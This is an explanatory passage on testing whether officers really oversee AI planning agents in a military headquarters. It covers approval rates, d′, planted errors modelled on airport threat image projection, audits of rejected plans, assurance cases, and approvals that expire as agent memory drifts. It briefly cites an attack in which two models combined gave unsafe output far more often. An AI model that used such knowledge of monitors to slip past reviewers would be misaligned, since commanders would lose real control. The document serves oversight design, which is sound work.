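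For urgent decisions, commanders can settle in advance what the agents or a junior officer may do, within what limits and until when. A hurried approval adds little, particularly if time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. Before the crossing, for example, the commander could authorise the agents to redirect bridging units between named sites for six hours, but not to take the last unit from either site. Annett and Giordano similarly accept more autonomy in time-sensitive operations as long as safeguards remain.

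An enemy can also create urgency by attacking in several places at once, and a hard-pressed staff will be tempted to call everything urgent. A named commander should therefore have to declare that the faster rules apply for a fixed period, and someone should review the decisions afterwards. The commander may still decide to attack now with a plan that nobody has fully checked, because waiting would be worse. That can be a sound judgement if the staff has told the commander which checks it skipped.

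## Testing whether the oversight works

A headquarters can add approval points and an opposing team and still not know whether its officers would stop a bad plan. Its most readily available figure is probably the approval rate, which software can count without extra work. Approval fatigue and better plans both raise that rate, so the headquarters has to find out separately how its officers treat good plans and how they treat bad ones.

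### Two captains with similar approval rates

Suppose that 3 per cent of the agents' plans are bad, and that two captains each review 1,000 plans.

| | Captain A | Captain B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected, out of 30 | 18 (60%) | 2 (7%) |
| Good plans rejected, out of 970 | 49 (5%) | 49 (5%) |
| Plans approved | 933 (93%) | 949 (95%) |
| Bad plans approved | 12 | 28 |
| d′ | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The approval rates differ by less than two percentage points, but Captain B approves more than twice as many bad plans. Someone who rejected 7 per cent of plans at random would have the same approval rate as Captain A.

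The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. The theory treats every plan as causing the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Bad plans cause more on average, but some good plans look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer rejects any plan that causes more suspicion than a certain threshold. A hit is the rejection of a bad plan, and a false alarm is the rejection of a good one. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the average suspicion that bad plans cause and the average that good plans cause, in standard deviations:

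d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 60 per cent becomes 0.25 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. Captain A's d′ is therefore 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Captain B's hit rate of 6.7 per cent becomes −1.50, which gives a d′ of about 0.1, hardly better than guessing.

The measure can mislead when reviewers become stricter. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 professional airport screeners inspect images normally and then with instructions to reject bags more readily. Their d′ fell when they were stricter, although they had not become worse at recognising weapons. The formula assumes that a reviewer's suspicion varies as much across good cases as across bad ones, but some weapons are much harder to spot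 than others. Errors in plans probably vary at least as much in how hard they are to spot. If Captain A followed the screeners' pattern and began to reject 20 per cent of good plans, they would catch about 74 per cent of bad ones, and their d′ would drop from 1.9 to 1.5 without any loss of skill. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure that allows for unequal variation. A headquarters should at least report the hit rate and the false alarm rate alongside d′.

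### What airports learned from planting threats

Calculating either rate requires knowing which plans were bad, and a headquarters seldom finds out, especially about plans it rejected. Naturally occurring errors are also rare. If 3 per cent of plans are bad, an officer has to review about 670 plans to see 20 bad ones.

Planting known errors solves both problems. Of 20 planted errors, Captain A should catch about 12 and Captain B about one. The measurement is still rough, because an officer who catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true hit rate from 36 to 81 per cent. Twenty errors are enough to tell these two captains apart, but not to rank two fairly good reviewers.

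Many airports already test their staff this way. In threat image projection, the X-ray system inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

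At one European airport, screeners detected 88 per cent of the planted images. That probably overstates how many real weapons they would find, because when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Screeners had complained, for example, of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on planted images also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

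A headquarters can test human oversight by planting errors in an agent's work. It would learn more from mistakes that agents have actually made than from obvious ones, such as a fuel figure a hundred times too high. For example, it could plant a memory entry that reports "one company" in a village but omits that cloud hid half the village.

The share of plans with planted errors matters too, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. An exercise in which half the plans contain an error will therefore make officers look better at finding errors than they are in daily work.

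Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens full of Ls for a rare letter T. When the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary screens. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and planting only Ts made them no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that planting drew people's eyes first to shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not make them search more of the screen. A headquarters that plants only fuel errors may therefore make officers better at finding fuel errors without helping them notice other problems, such as a failure to consider refugees.

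Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit from planting targets. They compared one observer who saw many planted targets with two observers who worked independently and saw none, keeping the workload equal. With images made to look like tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (d′). The study was small, and its comparison group had a second observer rather than no safeguard.

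The difference between the tasks may also explain the conflicting results. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, but a faint smudge is open to doubt, and people who expect more tumours may simply call more smudges tumours. Many errors in a campaign plan are also open to doubt, so a headquarters that plants errors should check whether its officers start rejecting more good plans.

### Signs that need no planted errors

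Officers' reasons for rejecting plans are easy to collect and reveal a lot about whether the oversight works. A colleague can check a reason like "Every option uses the northern bridge, and nobody has confirmed the southern one's load limit", but not "Not convinced". Requests for more evidence are also informative if they concern facts that could change the decision, but if a headquarters only counts the requests, officers will make pointless ones.

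Review time means little on its own, as the colonel who signed after 30 seconds showed. It is more useful when compared with the complexity of each plan. A major who spends two minutes on a swap of fuel trucks and an hour on the choice of crossing is dividing their attention sensibly, but if the same major spends five minutes on each, someone should ask why. The software can measure only how long the file was open, which may be longer than the major spent reading it.

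Later audits, in which other officers re-examine a sample of decisions, work best if they include rejected plans. In the example above, an audit of 50 approved plans from each captain would find about one bad plan in each sample, so it would not show any difference between the captains. But 27 per cent of the plans Captain A rejected were bad, compared with 4 per cent for Captain B. An audit of 20 rejected plans from each would find, on average, five bad plans from Captain A and fewer than one from Captain B. The auditors need to judge each plan by what the reviewer could have known, without being told how the operation turned out.

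### The costs of testing reviewers

All these measures involve watching the staff. Officers may accept this in an exercise but resent it in daily work, particularly if the scores affect promotion. They would then have a reason to protect their scores, possibly in ways that make oversight worse. An officer who rejects every plan catches every planted error, which is why the false alarm rate matters. Officers may also warn one another that a test is under way. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that airport screeners may look for signs that an image is artificial instead of looking for weapons.

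A headquarters can limit these problems by telling officers that it plants errors, reporting most results by team, and treating a low score first as a possible sign of overload. Twenty planted errors a year are too few to base a decision about an officer's career on. Airports use individual scores, but a screener sees far more bags than an officer sees campaign plans.

Planting errors in live operations is also more dangerous for an army than for an airport. A fictional gun exists only in one X-ray image, but a false load limit can spread. A planner may repeat it on the telephone, another headquarters' agents may read it, and the system may keep it in memory after the test. Officers who expect tests may also dismiss a real warning as a planted one.

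Planting errors is safer in exercises or in copies of old plans, on a system with no connection to the live one. The test is then less realistic, since everyone knows that no soldiers will carry out the plan. If a headquarters tests officers during live work, it should exempt urgent decisions, make the altered draft impossible to issue as an order, and have a named person confirm afterwards that the error is gone.

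### From test results to a system in use

Suppose the corps's officers catch 18 of 30 planted errors in a January exercise. That result does not by itself show that they would do as well during a river crossing in March. Engineers set out the reasoning for applying it in an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable, for example that officers stop at least half of all serious errors. The evidence is the January result. The argument is the reason that result still applies in March, perhaps that the plans are of the same kind, the officers have as much time and the agents behave as before.

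Richard and colleagues examined whether arguments of this kind hold for agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight underlying assumptions, which they sorted into four groups. Testers assume that they can describe in advance what a system might do, that the system will stay the same, that its parts will work together as they did separately, and that a person can supervise it.

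Agents weaken all eight assumptions. The claims may still be the right ones, and the tests still produce evidence, but the argument linking the evidence to the claims becomes weak. A programme could therefore pass every required test without establishing how its system will behave in the field. The review covered only public documents, and classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps.

In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two AI models each gave an attacker unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 43 per cent when the attacker combined them. A tester who checked each model only on its own would have missed this danger. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a planning system.

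Richard and colleagues think that testers could still support narrower claims if the methods mature.

| Narrower claim | Example in the river plan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can be trusted in a stated role and stated conditions | Comparing crossings when the engineering records are complete | War is harder to describe in advance than the roads and weather for a self-driving car, and an enemy interferes |
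| Testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps behind it | Noticing that no agent looked for the load limit | Checking steps is laborious, and AI judges can change their verdict when someone rewords the instructions |
| Software checks critical actions against rules before they happen | Blocking strikes near the quays without approval | A commander's intent is too vague to check directly |
| Testers know how much results vary between runs | Finding that 12 of 20 runs cross in the north | It takes many runs from the same starting memory |

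None of these claims shows that officers catch errors. Richard and colleagues identified human supervision as one of the weakened assumptions but did not assess how to restore it. Assessing this would require research on people, which the testing documents they reviewed did not cover. It would also require a reliable measure of the system's performance, because nobody can judge whether officers trust agents too much without knowing how often the agents are right.

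They call this the largest gap. They argue that until testers have criteria for good supervision, a promise of human oversight like the one made for Agent Network rests on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator exercises oversight. Planting errors for operators to catch could supply some of that evidence. Someone would still have to decide what share of the errors an operator must catch, and 60 per cent might be acceptable for fuel trucks but not for targets.

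### Approvals that expire

Testers usually re-examine software when its developer announces a change, such as a new version. An agent's memory can alter its behaviour without any such announcement, so results from a test in January may no longer apply by March.

Richard and colleagues therefore treat the decision to field a system as one the authorities must keep making. Each approval would have expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. It might lapse after six months, when someone adds a tool or subagent, or when the system's behaviour changes by more than a set amount. Aviation and nuclear power offer models for reopening approvals. Medical regulation offers a way to avoid constant interruptions by approving a limited range of changes in advance.

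To find out whether memory has changed the system, testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved version and give it some of the requests the live system receives. If the frozen copy proposes crossing in the south in a third of its runs and the live system never does, something in the live system's memory is probably responsible. Testers can then alter one memory entry at a time, holding everything else constant, to find which one matters. A person still has to judge whether the change is justified. The live system may have stopped proposing the southern crossing because a load limit was lost from its memory, or because its memory now records that the enemy mined the road.

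Wiping the agents' memory before every operation would keep the test valid, but it would also remove much of the commander's reason for using the system. Fielding the system in stages is a less drastic way to limit the harm while evidence accumulates. The corps might first run the agents beside a human staff without using the agents' plans, then let them estimate fuel, and later let them propose crossings. Officers would have to catch enough planted errors at each stage before the corps moved to the next.

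Changes in the reviewing officers or their workload should also reopen an approval. A test of majors who learned to plan by hand is weak evidence about how captains who never did will perform. If four officers reviewed 12 changes an hour in the test, the result does not show whether they could handle 120 an hour.

The main objection is that an approval could expire in the middle of a battle. A sensible rule would then reduce what the agents may do without asking, instead of switching them off. Retesting is also expensive. Mitchell and colleagues note that thoroughly testing an agent's many steps costs far more than testing single answers. Nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a new test. If the threshold is too low, the corps will be retesting constantly. But a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

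### What current rules require

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Planted errors measure something close to the second of these. Testers must also withhold some test data from the developers, a rule that would also stop a company from tuning its agents to the planted errors. Programme managers must set criteria for further tests after fielding.

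These requirements would suit planning agents well, but the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It therefore does not cover agents built on language models.

Pentagon guidance from 2025 covers testing during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls it critical to test human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's real performance. *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists as a problem that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

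Britain's JSP 936 requires the relevant people to understand an AI system's outputs. A tester could check this by asking officers to name a plan's main assumptions before they sign. Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, including British and NATO ones, covering eight areas, one of which was human-machine teaming.

Published trial results are a poor substitute for such tests. The U.S. Air Force's DASH figures show how fast people and software worked and how many of their options were viable, but not the operators' hit rate, which is the share of the software's bad options that they stopped. An armed force could publish its reviewers' hit and false alarm rates without disclosing any plans, although it would have good reason to keep secret which kinds of error the reviewers tend to miss.
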